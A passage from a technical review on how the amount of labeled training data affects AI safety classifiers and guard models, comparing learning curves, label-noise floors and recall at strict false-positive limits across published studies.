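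| Röttger and colleagues, hate speech | Pretrained models | 200 to 100 | 5.0 points of macro-F1 |
| Röttger and colleagues, hate speech | Pretrained models | 2,000 to 1,000 | 1.0 point of macro-F1 |
| Vangala and colleagues, sentiment in three languages | Linear, no pretraining | 8,522–14,172 to 400 | 2.6–4.4 points of macro-F1 |
| Kuramoto and Suzuki, lodging reviews, nine classes | BERT | 2,000 to 1,000 | 1.4 points of accuracy |
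| Kuramoto and Suzuki, movie reviews, two classes | BERT | 10,000 to 5,000 | 1.0 point of accuracy |
| Kuramoto and Suzuki, appliance reviews, five classes | BERT | 100,000 to 50,000 | 2.3 points of F1 |
| Kuramoto and Suzuki, drug reviews, ten classes | BERT | 100,000 to 50,000 | 4.3 points of accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, translation and summarization | Full fine-tuning | 100,000 to 25 million | 6–11% of reducible loss (α = 0.087–0.15) |
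| Zhang and colleagues, translation and summarization | LoRA | 8,000 to 100,000 | 2–6% of reducible loss (α = 0.025–0.081) |

Halving the training data lowers the score by about 1 point for a pretrained model with two classes and a few thousand examples, which is the case closest to a guard model. The loss is larger for tiny samples, tasks with many classes and classifiers without pretraining.

### How well a pilot predicts the full result

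A developer who is still collecting labels may want to predict the curve from a small pilot. Johnson, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting accuracy on large datasets from smaller pilot data*, tested this with fastText, a small, fast classifier. They trained it on 13 subsets of each dataset, from 1% to 100%, and tried 1,079 combinations of settings on each. On four development datasets, a power law with a floor predicted best when the fit gave more weight to the larger subsets. They then tested this method on four other datasets with 450,000 to 3.6 million training documents.

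The predicted error rate was typically off by 2% of its true value when the pilot used half of the data, and by 10% when it used a tenth. In the earlier example of a guard that misses 16% of harmful prompts, halving the data raised the miss rate by about a tenth of its value. The forecasting error is about a fifth of that effect with the larger pilot and about as large as the effect with the smaller one.

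The smaller forecasting errors also required choosing settings separately for each subset. When Johnson and colleagues chose the settings once on the whole pilot, the typical errors rose to 3% and 15%.

Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*, trained a six-layer transformer, apparently without pretraining, on four standard datasets of reviews, news and encyclopedia text. They combined three formulas: a power law without a limit, one with a limit and a four-parameter variant. From runs on 1% to 10% of the data, the combination predicted accuracy at 55% to 100% of the data with an average error of about 0.9 points. It therefore estimates final accuracy well, but it estimates the loss from halving the data poorly unless the errors at the two sizes happen to cancel, because that loss may itself be about 1 point.

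Predictions of where the curve levels off were worse. At the size where further gains fell below a small threshold, the estimated accuracy differed from the measured full-data accuracy by 2.4 to 5.6 points.

Kuramoto and Suzuki extrapolated much further, from at most 1,000 examples to as many as 100,000. They assumed that a model's score rises linearly with the logarithm of the total number of examples processed, counting repeats, and levels off later when the dataset is larger. Their predicted F1 for 30,000 movie reviews was 2.4 points too high, but leaving the 100-example runs out of the fit reduced the error to 0.2 points. For 100,000 drug reviews, they predicted 43.6% accuracy and measured 53.8%. They also predicted that the last halving of the drug-review data would lower accuracy by 0.3 points, but the measured drop was 4.3 points.

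A curve that fits the pilot data closely can still extrapolate badly. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) give an image-classification example in which an exponent of 0.24 best fitted the observed points but 0.40 best predicted the later ones. The two curves nearly overlapped over the observed range, which reflects the same trade-off between exponent and floor that Hoiem and colleagues found.

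In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) fine-tuned models with 10,000 to about 85 million parameters on nine tasks and found that how well a power law fit the results varied greatly between tasks. They varied model size rather than the number of labels, so their slopes can't be used to estimate the effect of halving the training data. A power law explained nearly all of the variation on SQuAD 1.1, a question-answering task with 87,599 training examples (R² = 0.998), but less on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task with 3,668 (R² = 0.763). All three tasks with fewer than 10,000 examples had an R² below 0.85.

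On SQuAD, the near-perfect fit also depended on tuning the settings for each model size. When every model used the largest model's settings, R² fell to 0.83 and the slope steepened from −0.22 to −0.30, because the smaller models performed worse with those settings. Reusing full-data settings when training on half of the data could distort a learning curve in the same way.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, finding smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%. They predicted task performance from a language model's pretraining loss, so 39% is not the share of labeled-data curves that follow a power law. The evidence is mixed even for pretraining. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power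 law in the training budget described accuracy well on several popular tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 3.56% for logistic curves on 66 tasks and 1.99% for a neural network trained to make the predictions.

Lourie and colleagues found that the same task could have a clean curve in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, because of details such as the number of answer choices. This finding probably does apply to labeled data, so a published curve for one guard may not reliably predict the curve for another, even when the two do similar work.

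### Unfamiliar inputs and strict thresholds

Nearly all of these curves measure performance on text that resembles the training text. Röttger and colleagues also tested their models on Multilingual HateCheck, which has about 3,000 test cases per language covering many kinds of hate, as well as harmless text that is easy to mistake for hate. These cases are closer to adversarial inputs than a random sample of tweets is, though they weren't designed to fool a particular classifier.

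One set of models was first trained on English examples that annotators wrote to be difficult. As the Hindi data grew from 10 tweets to 2,000, the Hindi model's macro-F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.60 on held-out tweets but fell from 0.62 to 0.33 on HateCheck. The Arabic model's rose from 0.54 to 0.70 on held-out tweets and fell from 0.67 to 0.31 on HateCheck. Halving the data from 2,000 tweets would have improved the HateCheck scores by 4 points for Hindi and 6 for Arabic. Röttger and colleagues attribute the decline to the narrow range of topics in the Hindi and Arabic datasets, which pushed the models toward labeling everything harmless.

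The Spanish-only model had the opposite problem. Halving its 2,000 tweets lowered its score by 1 point on held-out tweets and 4 points on HateCheck. An ordinary learning curve can therefore misstate how much performance changes on inputs unlike the training data, or even whether it rises or falls.

These experiments also don't show how well the classifiers work at strict thresholds. Macro-F1 and accuracy describe one operating point, usually the default, and the test sets are too small to measure much stricter ones reliably. The Hindi test set has 2,000 tweets, of which roughly 1,750 are harmless. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would allow fewer than two false alarms, so one unusual tweet could change the threshold and therefore the measured recall.

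Ivgi and colleagues' results weakly suggest that metrics with a threshold are harder to predict. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that have no answer, and its score depends on a confidence threshold for detecting them. Although SQuAD 2.0 has almost 50% more training examples than SQuAD 1.1, R² was only 0.797. When Ivgi and colleagues scored the same models on only the answerable questions, without the threshold, R² rose to 0.915.

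## Safety classifiers retrained on random subsets of their data

Sreedhar and colleagues measured a learning curve for their guard model, a Llama model that reasons before giving its verdict. For each of four subset sizes, they drew four random subsets of WildGuardMix and fine-tuned a separate model on each. The results show how much F1 depends on the number of examples and how much it depends on which examples are drawn.

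| Training examples | Average F1 | Standard deviation across subsets | F1 points lost per halving, down to the next smaller size |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 86,759 (all) | 0.841 | one training set | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 | 0.005 | 1.2 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 | 0.004 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.003 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 0.746 | 0.016 | |

Cutting the training data from 5,000 examples to 2,500 lowers F1 by 1.2 points. That is nearly four times the standard error of the difference, so the loss is probably real. A developer who trained only one model at each size could measure anything from no loss to a loss of about 2.5 points, because the choice of subset alone moves the score by around half a point. The 0.1-point drop between the full dataset and 5,000 examples is too small to distinguish from zero.

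Halving the training data from 5,000 to 2,500 examples lowered F1 by 0.4 points on prompts and 1.5 points on responses, so splitting the data may reduce an output guard's accuracy more than an input guard's.

It is unclear whether a guard without reasoning would have the same curve, because Sreedhar and colleagues reported no such models trained on the smaller subsets. They did train one on the full dataset to output only labels, and it scored 0.832. They based their claim that reasoning guards need less data on a comparison between that model and one trained on 5,000 examples with reasoning.

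### Two power laws for the same points

With error measured as 1 − F1, the results at the four subset sizes are compatible with two very different power laws, one with no floor and one with a floor of 0.15, roughly where the curve seems to level off.

| Fit to the four subset sizes | Exponent α | Predicted F1 on the full dataset | Predicted loss from halving the full dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
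| No floor | 0.21 | 0.915 | 1.3 points |
| Floor of 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.849 | 0.06 points |

The measured F1 on the full dataset was 0.841, so the version without a floor is clearly wrong. But it fits the results at the four smaller sizes to within 0.8 points, at least as well as the version with a floor does. A developer who had only those results would have had no reason to reject it, and would have expected about seven more points of F1 from labeling the remaining 80,000 examples.

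With an error floor of 0.15, only about one point of reducible error is left at 5,000 examples. Halving the data from there roughly doubles that error, which agrees with the measured loss. With the full dataset, reducible error is already close to zero, so halving the data adds very little.

### How disputed labels create a floor

Mistakes in the test labels can produce a floor of 0.15 even when a classifier gets every input right. Suppose a test set has 10,000 prompts, of which 710 are truly harmful, and the annotators mislabel a random 2.5% of each class. They mark 18 harmful prompts as harmless and 232 harmless prompts as harmful, so 924 prompts are labeled harmful, of which 692 truly are. A perfect classifier flags the 710 truly harmful prompts, so its F1 against these labels is 2 × 692 / (710 + 924), or 0.847, about 0.15 below a perfect score.

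When harmful content is rare, wrong labels on 2.5% of the test set are enough to produce a floor of 0.15, compared with about 15% on a balanced test set. More training data can't remove this kind of floor unless the training labels contain the same systematic mistakes and the classifier learns to repeat them.

Labels for harmful responses seem to be disputed often enough for this to matter. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, had three language models judge 3,481 responses from a Llama chatbot, and the judges disagreed on 24% of them. They disagreed on 13% of responses from a Qwen chatbot that refused more requests. This suggests that many labels depend on who assigns them, though disagreement between models isn't the same as a wrong label.

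Benchmarks also define harm differently. Sreedhar and colleagues' guard model, trained on the full dataset, scored 0.990 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts, and 0.725 on ToxicChat. More WildGuardMix data can barely raise the first score. It may also do little for the second if WildGuardMix and ToxicChat define toxicity differently, and averaging such scores makes the learning curve look flat.

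They also looked for difficult examples by having a trained guard classify every training example four times. It was right all four times on 85% of them. Further training with extra copies of the examples it got right just two or three times raised average F1 only from 0.841 to 0.848.

### What the average F1 hides

The average is flat between 5,000 examples and the full dataset partly because losses on some test sets cancel gains on others. On WildGuardMix's own test set, cutting the training data to 5,000 examples lowered F1 from 0.882 to 0.869 on prompts and from 0.785 to 0.777 on responses. On ToxicChat, the same cut raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.750. These figures come from one trained model per size, so some of each difference is probably noise. But a developer whose traffic resembles the training data can expect a somewhat larger loss than the average across test sets.

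The same researchers found a much larger discrepancy when they trained on Aegis 2.0. Cutting its training set to 5,000 examples lowered average F1 only from 0.846 to 0.841, but F1 on Aegis 2.0's own test responses fell from 0.844 to 0.740. The whole dataset has 34,248 examples, so the cut amounts to fewer than three halvings, and F1 on those responses fell by an average of more than 3.5 points per halving.

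A second training run might well show a smaller drop. Still, on Aegis responses, the guard trained on 5,000 Aegis examples scored slightly below the 0.770 of the guard trained only on WildGuardMix. The model apparently learned little from the smaller set about how the Aegis annotators judged responses, and this barely changed the average over nine test scores.

### Less data or less training?

Sreedhar and colleagues trained each model in the size study for the same number of epochs, or passes through its data, so the models with less data also trained for fewer steps. At their standard settings of five epochs and 32 examples per step, 500 examples give about 80 steps, 5,000 give about 780 and the full dataset gives about 13,600.

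In a separate experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained on 500 examples for 50 epochs, again about 780 steps, and F1 was 0.828, compared with 0.746 for the same number of examples in the size study. Longer training recovered 8.2 of the 9.4 points that seemed to separate 500 examples from 5,000. At an equal number of steps, a tenfold cut in data lowered F1 by 1.2 points, or about 0.4 points per halving.

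The comparison relies on a single model trained for 50 epochs, and scores vary widely between subsets of 500 examples. But the Llama model's score before fine-tuning, 0.774, supports the comparison. Five epochs on 500 examples lowered that score, which looks more like the result of training that stopped too early than of too few labels.

The exponent α also falls, from 1.05 to about 0.34, when it is calculated from the two results with equal training steps and a guessed floor of 0.15. Two points and a guessed floor can't establish an exponent, but they do show that the higher value came mostly from undertraining.

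Undertraining can't explain the flat part of the curve. The smaller subsets had fewer training steps, which put them at a disadvantage, but training on 5,000 examples still matched training on the full dataset with about a seventeenth of the steps.

Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, separated the two effects properly, though for search models rather than safety classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT models of five sizes to match queries with relevant passages, using between 5,000 and 320,000 labeled pairs. They trained each model past the point where its held-out loss was lowest, then compared these minimum losses. The minimum loss fell as a power of the number of pairs, with an exponent of 0.21 and no detectable floor, so halving the data raised it by about 15%. Changing the learning rate had little effect on the minimum and mainly changed how soon a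 model reached it.

The number of steps needed to reach the minimum grew with the 0.92 power of the number of pairs. With half the data, the best stopping point came after about 53% as many steps, so the best number of epochs hardly changed. That number was high, however, at around 100 for one mid-sized model with about 40,000 pairs and a learning rate close to the one Sreedhar and colleagues used.

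A fixed number of epochs may therefore be reasonable if it is large enough for every subset size. Five was apparently too few for 500 examples. A developer can avoid the problem by training each classifier until its validation score stops improving.

### Guards that have already learned the task

The flattest curve among these studies comes from a guard that needed very little further training. To make reasoning guards faster, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *PSRT*, replaced the written reasoning with a fixed block of about 250 learned vectors and trained only those vectors. For the size experiment they used GuardReasoner, Liu and colleagues' guard, in versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

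The vectors did not improve significantly on four benchmarks as the training set grew from 2,500 examples to 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. Each run lasted one epoch with 12 examples per step, so training also got longer, from about 200 steps on the smallest set to about 3,300 on the largest.

GuardReasoner had already trained on 127,544 examples, and the subsets came from that same collection, so the vectors only had to bring out what the model had already learned. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many labels a guard needs to learn what is harmful. If two guards shared the first stage of training and split the data for the second, the split would reduce their performance very little, and for the same reason they would probably remain very similar.

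In *Libra*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) directly measured the value of a first training stage. They trained a guard for Chinese text on about 240,000 synthetic examples, keeping only those that two language models had labeled the same way. They then fine-tuned it on about 18,000 responses to real prompts. They chose responses on which the two models disagreed and used new labels from GPT-4o.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy with the synthetic stage | Accuracy without it |
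|---|---:|---:|
| Smallest subset | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| All, about 18,000 | 86.5% | 83.5% |

Cutting the fine-tuning data to the smallest subset lowered accuracy by 4 points with the synthetic stage and by 16 points without it. In both cases, accuracy rose with more fine-tuning data. Higher accuracy was possible on the test labels, which came from three annotators and an expert, since GPT-4o scored 91% on them.

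But here too, the gain from more data could be partly a gain from more training steps, and the problem is more extreme. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for one epoch with 384 examples per step, so the full 18,000 examples gave only about 47 steps and a small subset would have given a few. The guard's accuracy was 84.6% after the synthetic stage alone, higher than after fine-tuning on the smallest subset. A very short round of fine-tuning seems to have made the classifier worse, as with the Llama model and its 500 examples.

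### Classifiers that kept improving

ForeSight, a classifier by Wang and colleagues, has a harder task. It has to predict whether a chatbot's response will be harmful as soon as the chatbot has generated the first token. It uses the chatbot's internal activations, which are the numbers the chatbot computes as it processes text. The method selects the most informative activations, averages groups that behave alike and passes the averages to a small neural network. Unlike a fine-tuned guard, this network is trained from scratch.

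The researchers pooled five datasets and retrained the detector on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the training data. Judging by the numbers of examples they kept, the full training set had about 2,100 responses for the Llama chatbot or 2,400 for the Qwen one. F1 was 63.4, 68.6, 70.0 and 72.1, respectively. Halving the full set lowered F1 by 3.6 points, and halving it again lowered it by another 5.2. The error (100 minus F1) grew by 13% and then by 16%, roughly following a power law with an exponent of about 0.2 and no floor.

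Latent Guard, another detector that works from a chatbot's activations, lost 3.4 points when its training data fell by half, and MULI, which uses the probabilities of the first output token, lost 2.9. A RoBERTa text classifier scored 49.84 at every size, which suggests that it gave the same answers each time and had learned nothing useful from the data.

The test set had about 260 to 300 responses, of which roughly 100 would be harmful for the Llama chatbot. A recall of 72% on 100 items has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is larger than the loss from halving the training data. The effect is probably real, because the rise was steady over four training-set sizes, but its size is uncertain. Wang and colleagues had also removed every response on which their three judges disagreed, which may have lowered the error floor and left more error that could be removed by adding data.

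*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the social media company Xiaohongshu, reports the largest loss at a large dataset size. Its system, CaseLaw, keeps a library of posts labeled by moderators. For each new post, it finds the 16 most similar cases, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label. The test task was to sort posts about conflict between men and women into four risk levels.

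| Cases in the library | Macro-F1 | Macro-precision | Macro-recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40,000 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| 20,000 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| 5,000 | 72.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 |
| 1,000 | 64.0 | 70.3 | 60.7 |

Halving CaseLaw's library from 40,000 cases to 20,000 lowered macro-F1 by 5.4 points. Each of the two halvings from 20,000 to 5,000 lowered it by about 3 points, so the curve steepened at the top of the range. The number of training steps can't explain these drops, because CaseLaw does not train on its cases. The retrieval settings stayed the same, however, and settings chosen for 40,000 cases may suit a smaller library less well.

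The last halving lowered precision by 4.4 points and recall by 6.3, so the share of posts missed at their correct level rose from 16.4% to 22.7%. One likely reason is that a smaller library should leave more posts without a similar enough stored case, and the system sends those posts to a human reviewer. Precision and recall are averaged over the four risk levels, including "safe", so they aren't the precision and recall of a guard that only separates harmful from harmless.

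CaseLaw resembles Hutter's toy classifier, which memorizes items and fails on new ones. CaseLaw's language models can recognize a reworded version of a known case, but the label has to come from a case already in the library. A fine-tuned guard can generalize further from the same examples. It is hard to say how much of the steep curve comes from retrieval, because the task was difficult for every method. With all 40,000 examples, a fully fine-tuned Qwen model reached an average precision of 77.2% and recall of 76.6%, and Lu and colleagues reported no learning curve for it.

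| Study | What the researchers retrained | Examples | Cost of halving |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Reasoning guard, fixed epochs | 86,759 to 5,000 | 0.02 points of F1 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Reasoning guard, fixed epochs | 5,000 to 2,500 | 1.2 points of F1 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Reasoning guard, equal steps | 5,000 to 500 | 0.4 points of F1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Learned vectors in a finished guard | 40,000 to 2,500 | no significant change |
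| Wang and colleagues | Small network on a chatbot's activations | about 2,100–2,400 to half | 3.6 points of F1 |
| Lu and colleagues | Library of labeled cases | 40,000 to 20,000 | 5.4 points of macro-F1 |

The curves are flat for large language models that could do much of the task before the last round of training and had to make only a yes-or-no decision. Systems have steep curves if they learn the labels almost entirely from the examples, or if they must draw fine distinctions under one company's policy. The number of examples alone doesn't predict which curves flatten. A reasoning guard was flat well below 40,000 examples, while CaseLaw was still improving quickly at 40,000.

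### Repeated and varied examples

The content of the examples also matters. Lu and colleagues kept the library at 40,000 cases with the same mix of labels and varied how many of the cases were near-duplicates of one another. Macro-F1 was 83.8 with no near-duplicates, 76.3 with half of the cases in near-duplicate groups, and 69.5 with three quarters in such groups.

The last of these libraries had only 17,240 distinct cases among its 40,000. It did worse than an ordinary library of 5,000 cases, which scored 72.3. Repetition must therefore have done harm, probably because copies of one case can fill many of the 16 places and outvote the other cases. Fine-tuning involves no such vote, so duplicates in a guard's training set may be less useful than new examples without being harmful.

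Duplicates also make halving the data look less harmful than it is. In the library with 17,240 distinct cases, the near-duplicate groups have about four members on average. A random half of the rows would contain at least one member of nearly every group, and close to 70% of all distinct cases. A classifier trained on that half would lose less than the halved row count suggests. But nearly nine in ten of the groups would have members in both halves, so classifiers trained on the two halves would learn from much of the same material. A flat learning curve on a repetitive dataset is therefore a poor reason to expect that splitting it will produce two different classifiers.

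The balance between labels had a similarly large effect. When Lu and colleagues made the most common label twice as frequent as the rarest, with the total unchanged, macro-F1 fell by only 2 points, but the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 71.9%. At a ratio of eight to one, the lowest recall was 51.4%. A random split of a large dataset keeps the proportions roughly intact, but it can divide a rare category unevenly by chance.

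Halving a mixed training set at random can affect its parts very differently. Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner on 86,759 examples from WildGuardMix, 27,186 from BeaverTails, 10,798 from the first Aegis dataset and 2,801 from ToxicChat. A random half would have about 43,400 WildGuardMix examples, which is far into the flat part of the curve that Sreedhar and colleagues measured, but only about 1,400 from ToxicChat.

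The 2,801 ToxicChat examples in GuardReasoner's training data may matter a lot to its performance on ToxicChat. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 78.8 on that benchmark, while the guard that Sreedhar and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix alone, from a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, scored 72.5. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, GuardReasoner scored 72.0 and the other guard scored 79.3. The two also differ in the source of their reasoning text, and GuardReasoner had an extra round of training on difficult examples, so the ToxicChat gap can't be attributed entirely to the ToxicChat data. But if those 2,801 examples account for even half of the 6-point advantage, the effect of splitting the training data on performance with chatbot traffic like ToxicChat's depends much more on them than on the other 124,743.

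## Measurements of recall at strict false-positive limits

An F1 curve like Sreedhar and colleagues' shows how a guard performs at its default threshold. A company that blocks whatever its classifier flags usually needs a much stricter threshold, because nearly all of its traffic is harmless. Few studies measure how recall at such a threshold changes with the amount of training data. Those that do often find that reducing the data lowers recall more than the change in accuracy would suggest.

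### How a strict limit sets the threshold

In *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), Hu, Piet and colleagues consider even a 5% FPR unacceptable for a chatbot, since one harmless prompt in 20 would go unanswered. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early Anthropic system that refused about 44% of traffic to the company's chatbot, Claude, and a later version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a successor that flagged 0.05% of traffic.

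The false-positive limit has to be even stricter for long sessions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) covers AI agents, whose whole session can be interrupted by a single false flag. Its test sessions average about 19 scored chunks of text, so if false alarms were independent, keeping them to 1% of sessions would require an FPR of about 0.05% per chunk.

To choose a threshold, a developer scores a collection of harmless messages and finds the score that only the permitted share exceeds. With 10,000 harmless messages and a limit of 0.1%, ten may score above the threshold. Recall is the share of harmful messages that score above it, and the exact scores of the other 9,990 harmless messages hardly matter. Suppose a classifier trained on half the data gives high scores to a few additional harmless messages that are unusual. Its accuracy barely changes, but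 the developer must raise the threshold, and the classifier then misses every harmful message that scored between the old threshold and the new one.

### MULI's learning curve

The most detailed measurements come from MULI, a detector that Hu and colleagues built. Given a prompt, a language model, here Llama 2 7B, assigns a score to every token that could begin its answer. Tokens that often begin a refusal tend to score higher when the prompt is toxic. MULI is a logistic regression that learns one weight per token and adds up the weighted scores. Hu and colleagues trained it on subsets of ToxicChat and tested each version on the same 362 toxic and 4,721 harmless prompts. The table shows how many false alarms each limit allows on this test set.

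| Training prompts | Accuracy | Recall at 10% FPR (472 false alarms) | Recall at 1% FPR (47) | Recall at 0.1% FPR (4) | Recall at 0.01% FPR (0) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,082 (all) | 97.72% | 98.3% | 81.2% | 42.5% | 24.0% |
| 4,000 | 97.64% | 97.8% | 79.8% | 41.4% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 | 97.25% | 98.3% | 73.8% | 32.3% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 97.03% | 97.8% | 69.1% | 27.9% | 12.2% |
| 500 | 96.95% | 97.0% | 66.9% | 30.1% | 10.2% |
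| 250 | 96.89% | 96.1% | 66.6% | 30.7% | 14.1% |
| 100 | 96.79% | 93.9% | 65.8% | 32.9% | 13.8% |
| 50 | 96.56% | 92.0% | 63.8% | 32.0% | 8.8% |
| 20 | 96.64% | 88.4% | 65.2% | 23.2% | 12.4% |
| 10 | 96.32% | 90.6% | 60.8% | 13.8% | 9.4% |

Halving the training set from 4,000 prompts to 2,000 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, recall at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) by 6.1 points, and recall at 0.1% FPR by 9.1 points. Recall at 10% FPR did not fall. Accuracy changed so little partly because only 7% of the test prompts are toxic, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 92.9% accurate.

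A change in accuracy is less misleading when expressed as a relative change in errors. Errors rose by 17%, from about 120 to 140. Misses rose by 30% at the 1% false-positive limit and by 16% at the 0.1% limit.

At 1% FPR, the recall lost by halving the dataset also grows with its size. Halving 500 prompts lowered recall by 0.3 points, halving 1,000 by 2.2, halving 2,000 by 4.7 and halving 4,000 by 6.1. Under a power law, the losses would shrink as the dataset grew. The slow start that Lin, Huang and colleagues found in fine-tuned language models could explain this, but so could undertraining, if Hu and colleagues gave every subset the same 500 passes as their main detector.

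Recall at 0.1% FPR fell from 32.9% to 27.9% as the training set grew from 100 prompts to 1,000, although accuracy and recall at 1% FPR rose throughout. The drop amounts to 18 of the 362 toxic prompts. Halving the training set from 1,000 prompts to 500 would have raised recall at 0.1% FPR by 2.2 points.

Sampling noise could produce a stretch like this. With 362 toxic prompts, the standard error is 2.6 points for a recall of 41% and about 3.6 points for the difference between two independent measurements. The 9.1-point loss is two and a half times the standard error of the difference.

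The harmless prompts also add noise. The 0.1% limit allows only four of them to score above the threshold, so the threshold's actual FPR on fresh traffic could be between roughly 0.03% and 0.2%. Between the 0.1% and 1% limits, each doubling of the FPR adds about 12 points of recall on average, so an FPR that is off by a factor of two could shift recall by as much as halving the data did. Some of this error cancels when the versions are compared, because they share a test set. At 0.01%, a single harmless prompt sets the threshold, which may be why the detector trained on all the data scored lower than the one trained on 4,000 prompts. The 1% figures are much more reliable because they are based on 47 false alarms.

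Disputed labels also matter more at strict limits. Hu and colleagues found that the harmless prompts with the highest scores were borderline cases, many of them sexual. If a good detector gives high scores to five arguably toxic prompts that are labeled harmless, those five account for all the false positives that a 0.1% limit allows.

MULI is an older, very light detector whose only trained part is linear, but with all its training data it caught 42.5% of toxic prompts at 0.1% FPR, compared with 5.3% for the original Llama Guard. Its curve shows that recall can fall sharply while accuracy barely changes, though the drop in recall may be quite different for a current guard.

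### What the loss does to precision

Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the FPR. Of all traffic, a share πR is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is harmless and flagged. Precision is therefore

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In a million prompts of which 1,000 are harmful, with a limit of 0.1% FPR, the version of MULI trained on 4,000 prompts would catch 414 harmful prompts and raise 999 false alarms, for a precision of 29%. The version trained on 2,000 would catch 323 with the same number of false alarms, for a precision of 24%.

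| Base rate | Precision with 4,000 training prompts | Precision with 2,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7.1%, as in ToxicChat | 96.9% | 96.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 80.7% | 76.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.0% | 3.1% |

At a fixed false-positive rate, a drop in recall barely lowers precision when harmful content is common, but lowers it almost proportionally when harmful content is so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct flags.

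A developer could instead loosen the threshold to keep recall at 41%. Based on a rough interpolation between MULI's results, this would require an FPR of around 0.2%, or twice as many false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to about 17%.

Some companies report recall at a fixed precision, which for Meta is 90%. With the same base rate and 40% recall, 90% precision requires an FPR of about 0.004%, or about one false alarm per 22,000 harmless prompts. ToxicChat's test set has less than a quarter that many harmless prompts, too few to show whether a detector meets that standard.

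### Larger detectors and activation probes

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *PromptShield*, with a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion parameters fine-tuned to detect prompt injections. These are instructions that an outsider hides in text an application will pass to its language model. About half of the training examples were attacks, and the test examples came from different datasets. The second column gives AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item.

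| Training examples | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.5% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.05% FPR |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.992 | 88.8% | 85.0% | 61.9% | 48.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.991 | 89.6% | 82.4% | 60.1% | 50.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.981 | 62.0% | 50.4% | 28.1% | 20.9% |

The detector trained on 1,000 examples has nearly as high an AUC as the one trained on 20,000, but at a 0.1% false-positive rate it catches fewer than half as many attacks. Each halving of the training data between 5,000 and 1,000 examples lowered recall by 12 to 14 points on average, depending on the false-positive limit.

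Halving the full set of 20,000 training examples lowered recall by 6.0 points at 1% FPR and 3.4 points at 0.1% FPR. At 1% FPR, this more than doubled the share of harmful items missed, from 5.2% to 11.2%. The loss at 0.1% FPR is within measurement error. Jacob and colleagues accepted any threshold whose FPR came within 25% of the target, and by interpolation a mismatch of that size could move recall by about 3 points. At 0.05% FPR, recall was slightly higher with half the data, but this is probably noise, since the test set has about 24,000 items and the limit allows at most 12 false alarms.

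The choice of base model affected recall more than this last halving did. With all 20,000 examples, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model caught 30.8% of attacks at 0.1% FPR, about as many as the larger model caught with 1,000.

Activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, can work with far fewer examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognize spam from between one and ten real spam messages. They then doubled the number of spam examples by adding messages written by another model, which helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Recall at 1% FPR rose by an average of 10.4 points for the five best probes, while AUC rose by only 0.026. At this scale, halving the positive examples would therefore lower recall by around 10 points. Spam is an easier concept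 than most kinds of harm, so the figure may not apply to them.

A guard that only uses a prompt avoids this problem because it needs no training labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% FPR, and the best language-model baseline caught 55%. Several probes did better than the fine-tuned models over the full range of thresholds, but at low FPR both the probes and the fine-tuned models did poorly compared with a prompted model.

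### Why the number of harmful examples can matter more

If the subsets of ToxicChat kept the original mix, MULI's 4,000 training prompts included about 302 toxic ones, and its 2,000 included about 151. A simple calculation shows why those counts matter so much. Suppose a detector scores a prompt by whether it lies closer to the average harmful example or the average harmless one. The detector has to estimate the difference between two averages, and if both classes are equally spread out, the variance of that estimate is

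σ² · (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples and σ² is the variance within each class. With 302 harmful and 3,698 harmless examples, halving both doubles the variance. Halving only the harmful examples raises it by 92%, and halving only the harmless ones raises it by 8%.

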